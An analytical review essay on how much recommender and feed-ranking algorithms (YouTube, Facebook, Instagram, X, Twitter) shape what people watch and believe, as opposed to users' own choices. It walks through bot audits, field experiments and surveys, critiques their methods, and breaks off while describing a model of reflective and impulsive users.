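Earlier studies gave conflicting answers. Some researchers recorded what real people watched, but usually not what YouTube had recommended to them. Others sent bots to click on recommendations, but did not know what a person with the same history would have watched instead. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) combined the two approaches. Its bots logged in to YouTube, imitated a real person for a while, and then either kept imitating that person or clicked on recommendations by a fixed rule.

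### Four bots with one history

The histories came from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing Nielsen recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. The researchers drew 24,871 histories, each a run of 120 consecutive videos, from the records of 4,583 panelists who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos. Only 1.12% of these histories consisted largely of far-right news, so the researchers over-sampled those. Of the 125 "focal users" in the main experiment, 93 had far-right histories and 32 had centrist ones.

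For each focal user, four bots with separate Google accounts did the following in early 2023:

| Bot | Videos 1–60 | Videos 61–120 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The user's own | The user's own |
| Up next | The user's own | The top video in the sidebar |
| Random sidebar | The user's own | A random pick from the top 30 in the sidebar |
| Random homepage | The user's own | A random pick from the top 15 on the homepage |

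After 60 videos, all four accounts had given YouTube the same evidence about their tastes. Any systematic difference in the next 60 videos therefore came from following the person's choices instead of a rule. The researchers repeated most of the runs because YouTube's recommendations vary somewhat even between identical accounts.

They gave each video the partisan score of its channel. The average score was 0, positive scores were to the right, and one standard deviation across videos was 0.08. Anything above 0.16 counted as far right. They then calculated:

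User's part = partisanship of the control bot's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

Suppose the control bot's videos average 0.15 and the up-next bot's average 0.07. The user's part is the difference, 0.08, so this person chose videos a full standard deviation more partisan than the recommendations alone would have produced. A negative result would mean that following the recommendations alone produced more partisan videos than the person chose.

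The gap was positive for all three rules. In a regression that adjusted for what each user had watched in the first phase, the baseline gap was 0.029 for up next, 0.016 for the random sidebar and 0.047 for the random homepage, or roughly 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6 s.d. The control and rule-following bots differed little for centrist users. The gap widened with the number of far-right videos in the user's history. Each one among the first 60 videos added about 0.003 to the up-next gap, so 20 of them would add 0.06. The gap did not change as the bots watched more videos, which is evidence against a gradual slide towards extremes. A separate experiment with far-left users gave similar results.

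The researchers also looked at people who had just watched several far-right videos in quick succession. After such a burst, the gap between the user and the bots grew, as the users moved towards more partisan videos faster than the recommendations did. Earlier work had shown that these bursts predict more partisan viewing later, and the growing gap suggests that this is not because the recommender overreacts to them.

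### What the subtraction leaves out

Hosseinmardi and her co-authors conclude that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences and that the recommender, if anything, moderates it. But real users chose the videos in the control path while on YouTube, and some of those choices were clicks on recommendations. The control path therefore doesn't show what people watch without recommendations.

In a hypothetical case, a sidebar holds 30 videos with an average score of 0.05, and a few of them score 0.20. The user always clicks on one of those few, while the random-sidebar bot picks at random and averages 0.05. Subtracting the bot's score from the user's attributes the difference of 0.15 to the user, and the recommender appears to be moderating. But YouTube supplied every video the user watched, and the user might never have found them without the sidebar. The method measures how much more partisan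 a person's choices are than passive clicking, but not how much the person depended on what the sidebar offered.

Earlier recommendations may also have influenced the first 60 videos. If YouTube introduced someone to far-right channels in 2018, the method counts the resulting taste as the user's own, much as the Netflix model did with the effects of old recommendations. The experiment covers only the next 60 videos, so it cannot show whether recommendations change tastes permanently.

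Comparison with real users is also an easy test for the recommender. The far-right focal users were selected from among the most partisan viewers in a panel of tens of thousands, so almost any other way of choosing videos would look moderate by comparison. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, did not use real users as a benchmark, and their results were less reassuring. They trained 100,000 bots, each on 100 videos from one of five political groups. For bots trained on very right-wing videos, the first homepage recommendation was also very right-wing 65.5% of the time. The equivalent figure for the very left was 58%.

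The two studies are compatible. In Haroon's data, moving a bot's training one point to the right moved its first eight homepage recommendations only 0.36 points to the right on average. A homepage can therefore lean clearly towards a user's side and still be milder than what the user has been watching. Haroon and colleagues also found little increase in slant as the bots followed recommendations. Over 20 up-next videos, the average slant of the congenial videos that the very right-wing bots watched went from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale that ends at 1. The share of recommendations from conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic channels grew as the bots watched more videos. It never exceeded 2.5%, but over 32% of the bots received at least one such recommendation.

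### How quickly YouTube forgets

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also ran the reverse test, in which the user changes while the ranking method stays the same. Bots watched either 30 or 120 videos from a far-right user's history, then switched to videos from a centrist user's history. The researchers counted how many videos it took for the recommendations to look like those of someone who had been a centrist all along.

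The sidebar's average partisanship came close to neutral after about 30 videos, whether the bot's far-right history was short or long. The homepage's average did too, but a small share of far-right videos remained there after 90 videos, and the decline took longer for bots with the longer history.

We would expect this if choices steer what people are shown. But the sidebar may have changed quickly less because YouTube forgot the bots' earlier viewing than because it recommends videos similar to the one playing. Chen and colleagues found that 41.1% of the recommendations beside videos from extremist channels led to other extremist-channel videos, while such recommendations were very rare beside mainstream news. Switching was also easier for the bots than it would be for a person. They stopped watching far-right videos all at once, could not be tempted by the ones still on the homepage, and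 had a script that listed 30 centrist videos to watch in a row. They never pressed "Not interested", so their results don't show whether that button works.

### How people reach extreme channels

To see which recommendations real people act on, Chen and her co-authors had 1,181 Americans install a browser extension in the second half of 2020. The extension saved what each person watched and the recommendations on each YouTube page. Scholars and subject experts had classified some channels as extremist and others as "alternative", a milder category that includes "anti-woke" commentators.

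Few participants watched either kind of channel. 6.1% saw any video from an extremist channel, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on these videos. Viewers tended to have scored high on hostile sexism in a survey two years earlier. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel made up 84.7% of views of extremist-channel videos, and the equivalent figure for alternative channels was 92.9%.

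The researchers then defined "rabbit hole" precisely enough to count instances of it. Each row of the table adds a condition to the row above.

| Condition | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The channel was of a more extreme type than the one they were watching | 0.07% | 5.4% |
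| They did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| They did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

One visit in 10,000 is very few, but 3% of people in five months matters more on a service of YouTube's size. The last two conditions also exclude anyone who had subscribed because of an earlier recommendation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the people most open to such videos may have found them before 2019. They treat their counts as a lower bound.

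Links from other websites, the other main route, brought 46.6% of the views of extremist-channel videos and 52.4% of the views of alternative-channel videos, compared with about 41% for ordinary videos. The University of Pennsylvania's *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* summarizes an earlier panel study by Hosseinmardi's group with a similar pattern. In that study, 36% of far-right views followed another video, and nearly 55% came from outside links, searches or the YouTube homepage. The homepage consists largely of recommendations, so some of that 55% also came through the recommender.

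Subscribing to channels and following links give users more control than picking from a sidebar, because they can bring in videos that YouTube had not recommended. The most partisan viewers seem to do both heavily, which would help explain why their viewing was so much more partisan than the recommendations in the bot experiment. Their behavior is therefore a poor guide to that of people who mostly watch whatever comes next.

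### Outcomes other than partisanship

Whether users or the algorithm steer viewing can depend on the outcome measured. Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, found that users were in mild ideological echo chambers, mainly because of their own behaviour. But the algorithm kept them on similar content by favouring videos like the one they were watching. According to the blog post *Echochambers and Rabbit Holes* (2026), which appears to describe the same study, 1,639 people took part in late 2020 using their own YouTube accounts. Half chose videos freely and half had to click by a rule, such as always taking the second recommendation. The second group played the same role as Hosseinmardi's bots, but they were real people using accounts with their full histories.

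Brown and colleagues found that following recommendations led everyone, left or right, towards moderately conservative videos and a narrower range of views. They found no path to ever more extreme videos. An audit with 360 bots, *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, reported a leftward lean. The two studies used different designs and scored videos differently, so the direction of any overall lean remains unsettled.

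Other audits from 2026 measured things a partisanship score would miss. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) examined the languages of the videos YouTube offers in Kyrgyzstan, because caregivers there wanted to know whether it was steering their children towards non-Indigenous content. In *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026) had bots read news articles on other sites and then return to YouTube. The recommended videos became slightly more similar to known false claims when the browser allowed tracking, but not when it blocked tracking. The results are preliminary and the shift was small (0.0134 on a similarity scale whose maximum is 1), but they suggest that feeds are shaped partly by behaviour users never meant as a choice about YouTube.

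### Changing what people can pick

The bot studies cannot show how people react when recommendations change. Liu, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025). They built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in all. In the first three, participants watched a starting video and then chose each next video from four recommendations. For a random half of participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched and one took the other side. The rest got two from each side.

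With the slanted mix, the share of liberal videos among liberals' picks was 6 percentage points higher than with the balanced mix, and among conservatives' picks it was 12 points lower. People choosing at random would have shifted by about 12 points because the videos on offer had changed. Participants favoured their own side by only 4 to 5 points more than chance, so the mix affected their choices much more than their own taste did. This may be partly because people could not always tell a video's politics from its thumbnail. They also had no search box, subscriptions or outside links for finding other videos.

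Opinions hardly changed. On a policy scale from 0 to 1, the slanted mix produced only two detectable shifts, both in the third experiment, of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates whose starting video was conservative. The fourth experiment, which removed choice altogether, found no difference in opinions between people shown increasingly extreme videos and people shown videos of constant extremity. Moderates' opinions did shift slightly with the side their starting video took, so the lack of a difference was not simply due to an insensitive measure.

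Sessions averaged 23 minutes, so Liu and colleagues cannot rule out effects that build up over months, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. Unlike YouTube's, their recommendations did not adapt to each person's history. The stock of videos also stayed fixed, as in other experiments on individual users. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what is available to everyone, including viewers whose opinions recommendations have not changed.

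## Facebook, Instagram and X: switching the ranking off and on

Two field experiments, run on people's own accounts, tested whether a feed changes its users' opinions. One switched Facebook and Instagram users from a ranked feed to a chronological one for three months around the 2020 US election. The other switched some X users from ranked to chronological and others the opposite way, for seven weeks in 2023.

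### Three months in date order

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) reported the first experiment in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, part of a partnership between academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. According to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, American adults joined through invitations at the top of their feeds in August 2020 and agreed to share their activity and complete five surveys. More than 20,000 people took part on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram. From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the algorithmic feed.

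People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both services, and they liked, commented and reshared less. Iyer's figure of a 73% fall in daily time looks like a mistake, because the primer's account of a companion experiment gives 73% as how much more time the unchanged group spent on Facebook than the average US user. Some of the lost time went to rival services. Over the whole study, people with the chronological feed spent 36% more time on TikTok (2.19 hours) and 20% more on YouTube (5.63 hours).

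What people saw on Facebook changed as well.

| Content on Facebook | Effect of the chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Posts from politically like-minded sources | Down from 53.7% to 48.1% of the feed |
| Posts from sources on the other side | Down from 20.7% to 18.7% of the feed |
| Political content | Up 15.2% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | Up 68.8% |
| Uncivil content | Down by almost half |

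Moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences filled more of the feed instead. But the surveys showed no detectable change in issue polarization (how far apart people's policy positions are) or affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other). Knowledge of the news, turnout and other political participation did not detectably change either. In companion experiments, the researchers removed reshared posts or cut content from like-minded sources by about a third, and again found no effect on polarization.

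The ranking therefore strongly influenced how long people stayed and what they saw, but their opinions held steady, as we would expect if people's own choices and convictions matter more than the ranking. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic team, said in UT Austin News' *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms in 2020 Election* (2023) that they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. They suggested that three months might have been too short, that the services had already been around for many years, or that people also get information elsewhere.

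According to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*, Stroud said the papers did not support all of Meta's public statements about them. A representative of *Science*, which published three of the first four papers, wrote to Meta that its algorithms seemed to be an important part of what keeps people divided, but the chronological-feed experiment does not establish that either.

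### Meta's emergency changes

The control group is supposed to show what happens under the usual ranking, but Meta altered that ranking during the experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the company made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed, intended to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud after the election. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes.

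Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta to calculate the share of all news views that went to untrustworthy outlets. Between election day and early March 2021, this share was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. In the experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower on the algorithmic feed than on the chronological one. This is the same gap as the 68.8% increase in the table, which uses the algorithmic feed as the baseline. Bagchi and colleagues concluded that the emergency changes might account for a considerable part of this gap.

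As a rough calculation, suppose the chronological feed scores 100 for untrustworthy content, which puts the algorithmic feed at 59.1. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and applied throughout the experiment, the usual ranking would have scored about 78 (59.1 ÷ 0.76). It would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but the gap would have been about 22% instead of 41%.

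Neither assumption is exact. The experiment began almost six weeks before the election, so the changes covered only part of the experiment, but a surge in false claims after the election may have hidden some of their effect. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets, and Guess and colleagues used Facebook's records of accounts with repeated reports against them.

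The finding on attitudes has a similar limitation. For part of the three-month study, the researchers compared the chronological feed with a ranking that Meta had made unusually cautious, rather than with Facebook's ordinary ranking.

Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* summarized the response. An editor at *Science* said the paper did not need a correction but worried about how people would cite it with another election approaching. Meta said it had been open with the researchers about its actions, and both Meta and the researchers said the company did not control the paper's conclusions. The researchers had acknowledged in the paper that a different ranking might have produced different results. These statements do not establish how much the emergency changes affected the findings.

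If the 24% estimate is roughly right, Meta substantially changed the news Americans saw without any user choosing a new setting. Platforms do not have to announce such changes, and Bagchi and colleagues warned that a company could improve its ranking while it knows researchers are studying it.

### Switching in both directions on X

The Meta experiment could test only what happens when people lose a ranking they are used to. Researchers could test the reverse on X because in 2023 users could already choose between an algorithmic "For you" tab and a chronological "Following" tab. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues therefore ran two experiments at once, without X's cooperation, for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026).

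The polling company YouGov recruited American adults who said they used X at least several times a month. At the start, 76% used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, between July and September. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 also completed the last. About 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

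Among the 1,206 people who began with the chronological feed, 580 switched to the algorithmic feed and 626 stayed. Among the 3,759 who began with the algorithmic feed, 1,841 switched to the chronological feed and 1,918 stayed. For each starting feed, the table shows how those who switched differed from those who stayed, in standard deviations. For political attitudes, positive numbers are shifts in a conservative or pro-Kremlin direction.

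| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All attitudes to policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

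Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome except partisanship and affective polarization, while switching it off had no significant effect on any of them. The comparison for switching off included about three times as many people, so a small sample does not explain the lack of significant effects.

The shift of 0.12 standard deviations in overall attitudes would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect could be anywhere from very small to nearly twice the estimate. On one question, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

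Republicans and independents seemed to account for most of the change, while Democrats' views hardly moved, although the sample was too small to test this difference reliably. Lack of exposure does not explain the difference, because the algorithm changed the mix of political posts more for Democrats. The conservative share of political posts in their feeds was 5.4% in the chronological feed and 9.3% in the algorithmic one, compared with 52.4% and 54.2% for Republicans and independents. The people whose opinions moved were already more open to the conservative message.

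These results are consistent with the Meta experiment. In both studies, switching the algorithm off had no detectable political effect, and neither study found a change in affective polarization. The effects on X appeared only when people switched to the algorithm, which the Meta study did not test, and they were in opinions about current issues, which may be easier to change than party loyalty. Outside researchers have, however, shifted affective polarization by re-ranking X's feed themselves.

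X and Facebook are also different services, and an algorithm's effects may differ between settings. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, suggested in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that X's system promoted the most engaging content, which happened to be conservative in that setting. In another country, the same kind of ranking might favour the other side.

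### How a follow outlasts the ranking

Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference between switching on and switching off through the accounts people follow. The process has four steps.

1. The algorithm shows users more posts from political activists. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see in each feed. Activists wrote 27.3% of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 21.5% of those in the chronological feed. Posts from news outlets fell from 26.7% to 11.3%.

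2. Some users follow these accounts. Among people who began with the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account after the experiment, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The share of conservative activists among the accounts they followed rose by 0.18 s.d. The researchers found no significant change in how many liberal accounts or news outlets people followed.

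3. The new follows change the chronological feed. The researchers compared the posts that people in both groups saw, or would have seen, under the "Following" tab. After seven weeks with the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points (60%) higher. The share from conservative activists was 6.1 points (28%) higher. There was no such difference before the experiment.

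4. The follows remain when the algorithm is gone. People who switched from the algorithmic to the chronological feed did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed. They continued to see posts from accounts they had already chosen, including any they had found through the algorithm.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. A user follows 100 accounts that each post once a day, and none of them belongs to an activist. The user switches to the algorithmic feed, likes some activists' posts and follows five activists who each post four times a day. When the user returns to the chronological feed, 20 of its 120 daily posts (17%) come from activists. Activists make up less than 5% of the followed accounts, but they post more often, and a chronological feed does not reduce their share of posts.

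If a researcher starts studying this user only after those follows and then switches the algorithm off, the activists' posts appear in the feed both before and after the switch. The comparison therefore misses part of the algorithm's influence. To detect that part, the researcher would have to compare this user with a similar one who had never had the algorithm.

The evidence is strongest for the first two steps, because the researchers saw both feeds directly and measured the effect on follows in a randomized comparison. The third step relies on the small group who ran the extension again at the end. The fourth is partly an inference from other people who had used the algorithm before the study, and nobody knows which of their follows came from it. The researchers did not switch the algorithm off again for the people who had gained new follows and check on them later.

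New follows are also unlikely to explain the whole change in opinions. The algorithm increased the share of people following any conservative account by 3.7 percentage points. If only those people had changed their minds, each would have had to move by an implausible 3.2 s.d. or so to produce an average shift of 0.12 s.d. (0.12 ÷ 0.037). People who already followed such accounts may have followed more of them, but the posts the algorithm showed directly probably mattered too. The new follows better explain why the influence can last after the algorithm is switched off.

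### Why switching off need not undo an effect

Opinions can also last without help from a list of followed accounts. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, give the example of Duolingo, a language-learning app. If researchers stopped long-time users from practising for a week, the users would lose very little of the language, but it would be wrong to conclude that Duolingo had taught them nothing. This is an example of hysteresis, which means that a system's state depends on its history, so removing a cause does not necessarily reverse its effect.

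The ranking's past influence could therefore persist through the accounts a person follows and through what the person already believes. Gauthier and colleagues have evidence for the first, but their experiment does not show how much each contributes.

One way to separate them would be to remove the followed accounts' posts as well. Experiments in which people leave a service come close to this. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. In another, leaving during the 2020 election reduced reported net votes for Trump, but the result did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance. These findings fit the idea that followed accounts sustain opinions, but leaving a service also changes many other things, including how much news people see and how they spend their time.

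By 2020, many participants in the Meta experiment had used ranked feeds for years. Their opinions might have held steady without ranking because it had never affected them, or because an earlier effect persisted. The experiment does not show which explanation is right, but it does show that switching to a chronological feed for three months is not a quick way to reduce polarization.

This also makes it harder to divide control between users and a ranking. Participants chose whether to follow activists, and most did not, but the algorithm affected which accounts they came across. Once a user has followed an account, its posts look like the user's own choice, even in a feed with no ranking. Crediting the user with the whole list of followed accounts would overstate how much of the feed the user had determined.

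A user may discover a useful account through the algorithm and be glad to keep following it. The experiment shows that the suggestion had a lasting effect, but not whether people would endorse the result on reflection.

### People who had already left the default

Another possible explanation for the asymmetry is that people who had chosen the chronological feed may react differently to an algorithm than other users do. The X experiment randomly assigned the feed people used during the study, but not the one they had used before it. It therefore measured the effect of switching the algorithm on only in people who had previously chosen the chronological feed, and few users ever leave the default.

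They were slightly older than the others (51.6 years on average, compared with 50.1), more likely to have a college education (63% compared with 56%), and more likely to use X for hard news (73% compared with 68%). Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on such characteristics, and the results remained similar. The researchers also used these characteristics to predict who would have started with the chronological feed, and found that the prediction did not explain who responded to the switch.

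These checks cover only what the researchers measured. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people with a stronger desire for control, for example, might both choose a chronological feed and respond differently to new content. The algorithm's effect on a typical newcomer could therefore be larger than estimated, if such people resist its suggestions, or smaller, if they are unusually interested in politics and follow activists more readily.

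In a better test, researchers would randomly give the algorithm to some new X users and later switch it off for a random half of that group. They could then see which follows and opinions remained, without comparing people who had chosen different feeds in the past. Everyone in the existing study already used X regularly, so it provides little evidence about newcomers, the sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán told Science Media Centre Spain. She added that nobody knows whether the effect fades or grows in the long term.

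### Effects on the network around each user

Both experiments may also underestimate the effect of everyone switching. A participant with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through an algorithm and then reshared. This brings some of the ranking's influence into the unranked feed and makes the two groups more alike. Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect this kind of spillover to push most estimates towards zero.

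They also cite an experiment in which Facebook showed Americans a message saying how many others had voted. The message produced about 60,000 additional votes among the people who saw it and another 280,000 through their friends. A study of only the direct effect would have missed more than four fifths of the total. Nobody has shown that a ranked feed's political effect spreads this way, but the example shows why an average across separate individuals can miss a much larger effect.

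*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) simulates a chronological feed for a whole network. It models how Italian Twitter users retweeted politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. One part of the model determines whose posts each user sees, and the other determines which of those posts the user retweets. To imitate a chronological feed, the simulation shows users only posts from accounts they had retweeted the month before, in proportion to how often those accounts posted.

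The change reduced retweets by an average of 1.5 per user per month and spread people's attention over more accounts. It also made the network less segregated. Modularity, which is higher when accounts fall into clusters with few followers in common, fell in every simulation, by 0.11 on average. When only a random 10% of users switched, it still fell in 86% of simulations. The organization of a debate could therefore change even if a survey found no difference in anyone's attitudes.

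The simulation is weaker evidence than an experiment, however. In tests against the real data, the model followed changes in segregation only moderately well (a correlation of 0.61). It also assumes that people would look at as many posts without the algorithm, whereas Meta's users spent much less time on the services without it. Pisani and colleagues also treat what politicians and news outlets posted as fixed, so their model leaves out the effect on authors that Clementson describes.

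## Twitter and X: when what people respond to is not what they say they want

A revealed preference is what someone's behaviour suggests they want, and a stated preference is what they say they want. Engagement ranking relies almost entirely on revealed preferences. If the two differ, a feed can follow its users' choices closely and still show them things they would rather not see. Selection-based oversight of other systems could have the same problem.

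### Asking people about their own feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what people respond to on Twitter with what they say they want. The study took place in February 2023, a few months before Twitter became X. The researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets of each person's algorithmic feed while an overlay hid the page. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about them. They could take part once in each of four rounds.

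For each tweet, participants rated the emotions the author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves. If they considered a tweet political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and how it made them feel about each side. Finally, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it, answering "yes", "indifferent" or "no".

The table shows how the algorithmic feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

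| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 | No detectable difference |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 | – |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 | – |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

With the algorithm, readers felt more of every emotion in the survey, including sadness and anxiety. The researchers had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, because companies tend to keep ranking changes that bring people back.

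The last row compares what people responded to with what they said they wanted. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the algorithmic feed. When asked, however, people preferred that feed only slightly overall, and they preferred the chronological feed for political tweets.

The differences in the answers are small in absolute terms. In the preprint of the study, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) averaged the answers, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as −1. For political tweets, "yes" led "no" by about 52 percentage points in the chronological feed and 47 in the algorithmic one, so people still wanted most of the political tweets the algorithm picked. Tone differed more, with 62% of political tweets in the algorithmic feed expressing anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed.

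Some of these effects may not come from engagement ranking. Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, wrote 1,387 of the tweets in the algorithmic feeds, about 8% of the total, but only 151 of those in the chronological feeds. Platformer alleged at the time that Twitter had changed its code to boost Musk's tweets, which Musk denied.

The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. They reported how each tweet made them feel right after reading it, and those feelings may fade quickly. That would fit the Meta experiment, which found no change in affective polarization after three months.

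### Ranking by the answers

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third feed for each person. They sorted the twenty or so tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them, broke ties at random, and kept the top ten. Compared with the algorithmic feed, this feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets.

But nearly all the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility fell because the new feed showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Readers' feelings about the two sides were not detectably different with the new feed than with the algorithmic one. Ranking by stated preference could therefore make a feed calmer while exposing people to more content that reinforces what they already believe.

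In an earlier study of Facebook, Agan and colleagues found the opposite for race and religion, where ranking by stated preference reduced the share of posts from the user's own group. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side deliberately, whereas some other group biases are more automatic and weaken when people stop to think.

The test used only about twenty tweets per person, and engagement ranking had chosen half of them. Civil tweets from the other side may have been too rare for anyone to ask for more. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, hostile content fell sharply and readers got no extra exposure to their own side.

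### Values, likes and replies

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared feeds with people's general values instead of their opinions of particular posts. In September and October 2024, 715 American X users installed a browser extension that recorded their For You and Following feeds. The researchers also measured how important each person considered each of 19 values from a standard psychological scheme, including tradition, caring and hedonism. A language model trained on human judgements estimated which of these values each post expressed.

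The researchers then looked only at posts from accounts people followed and measured which values made a post more likely to reach the For You feed. They compared this pattern with each person's priorities using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 for unrelated ones.

People mostly followed accounts whose posts fitted their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The algorithm's selection from those posts correlated negatively with their values, at −0.15. The algorithm favoured posts about following rules, keeping society safe and upholding tradition, and demoted posts about caring for people, being dependable and protecting nature.

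A correlation of −0.15 is weak. It describes which posts gain from the ranking, and a feed drawn from well-matched accounts could still fit the user's values fairly well even if the ranking slightly favors the posts that fit them less.

To find the source of the push, the researchers recorded what people did on X over the next 24 hours. The table shows how closely these people's values matched the posts X amplified and the posts they responded to.

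| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| The same, in a second study | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reported that users engage more with content they disagree with. The figures do not support this claim for engagement overall, because likes and reposts matched users' values quite well. Only replies did not, and they made up 6.8% of interactions.

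Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies matter out of proportion to their number, because X gives a predicted reply much more weight than a predicted like. In the code Twitter published in 2023, the ratio was as high as 27 to 1. Suppose a user's next 1,000 interactions will be 68 replies and 932 likes, and the system predicts these rates correctly. If a like is worth 1 point and a reply 27, replies contribute 1,836 points to the scores, about two thirds of the total, and likes contribute 932. At the August 2026 ratio of 10 to 1, replies would contribute 42%.

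This could produce a feedback loop. When a user argues with a post they dislike, the system predicts more replies to similar posts and ranks them higher, so the user sees more posts to argue with. The table suggests that Democrats more often reply to posts that clash with their values. If so, the loop would be stronger for them.

But the evidence for this explanation is thin. The researchers recorded only 961 interactions by 149 people with posts whose values they had measured. If 6.8% of these were replies, there were about 65, split between supporters of the two parties. The researchers acknowledge that a larger study needs to test the mechanism causally.

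The party difference could also arise without a personal loop. The algorithm favoured posts about tradition, rules and security. If Republicans care more about these values, a ranking that amplified such posts equally for everyone would suit Republicans better. Across X, the posts with the most engagement were also closer to Republicans' values than to Democrats'.

The size of the party difference is also uncertain. Three of the researchers wrote in *Stuff* that the amplified content was more than four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans. That ratio divides by a number close to zero. In the second study, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive, so no such ratio exists.

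Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has confirmed part of the explanation. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Bier as writing that predicted replies had contributed most to people seeing "ragebait", or posts designed to provoke anger. Bier said X had known that angry replies brought people more of it. According to Bier, in July 2026 X greatly increased the weight of predicted replies to friends' posts, which cut ragebait roughly tenfold. The feeds in the study predate that change.

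### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain more generally how people's behaviour can differ from their preferences. They compare a feed to a party where a guest finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest might be hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably welcome a refill.

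In their model, each user has a reflective self and an impulsive self. The reflective self gets value from some number of items and then has had enough. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item, and if that item is tempting enough, the user moves on to the next one whether or not the reflective self wants to. The model has four quantities:

- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
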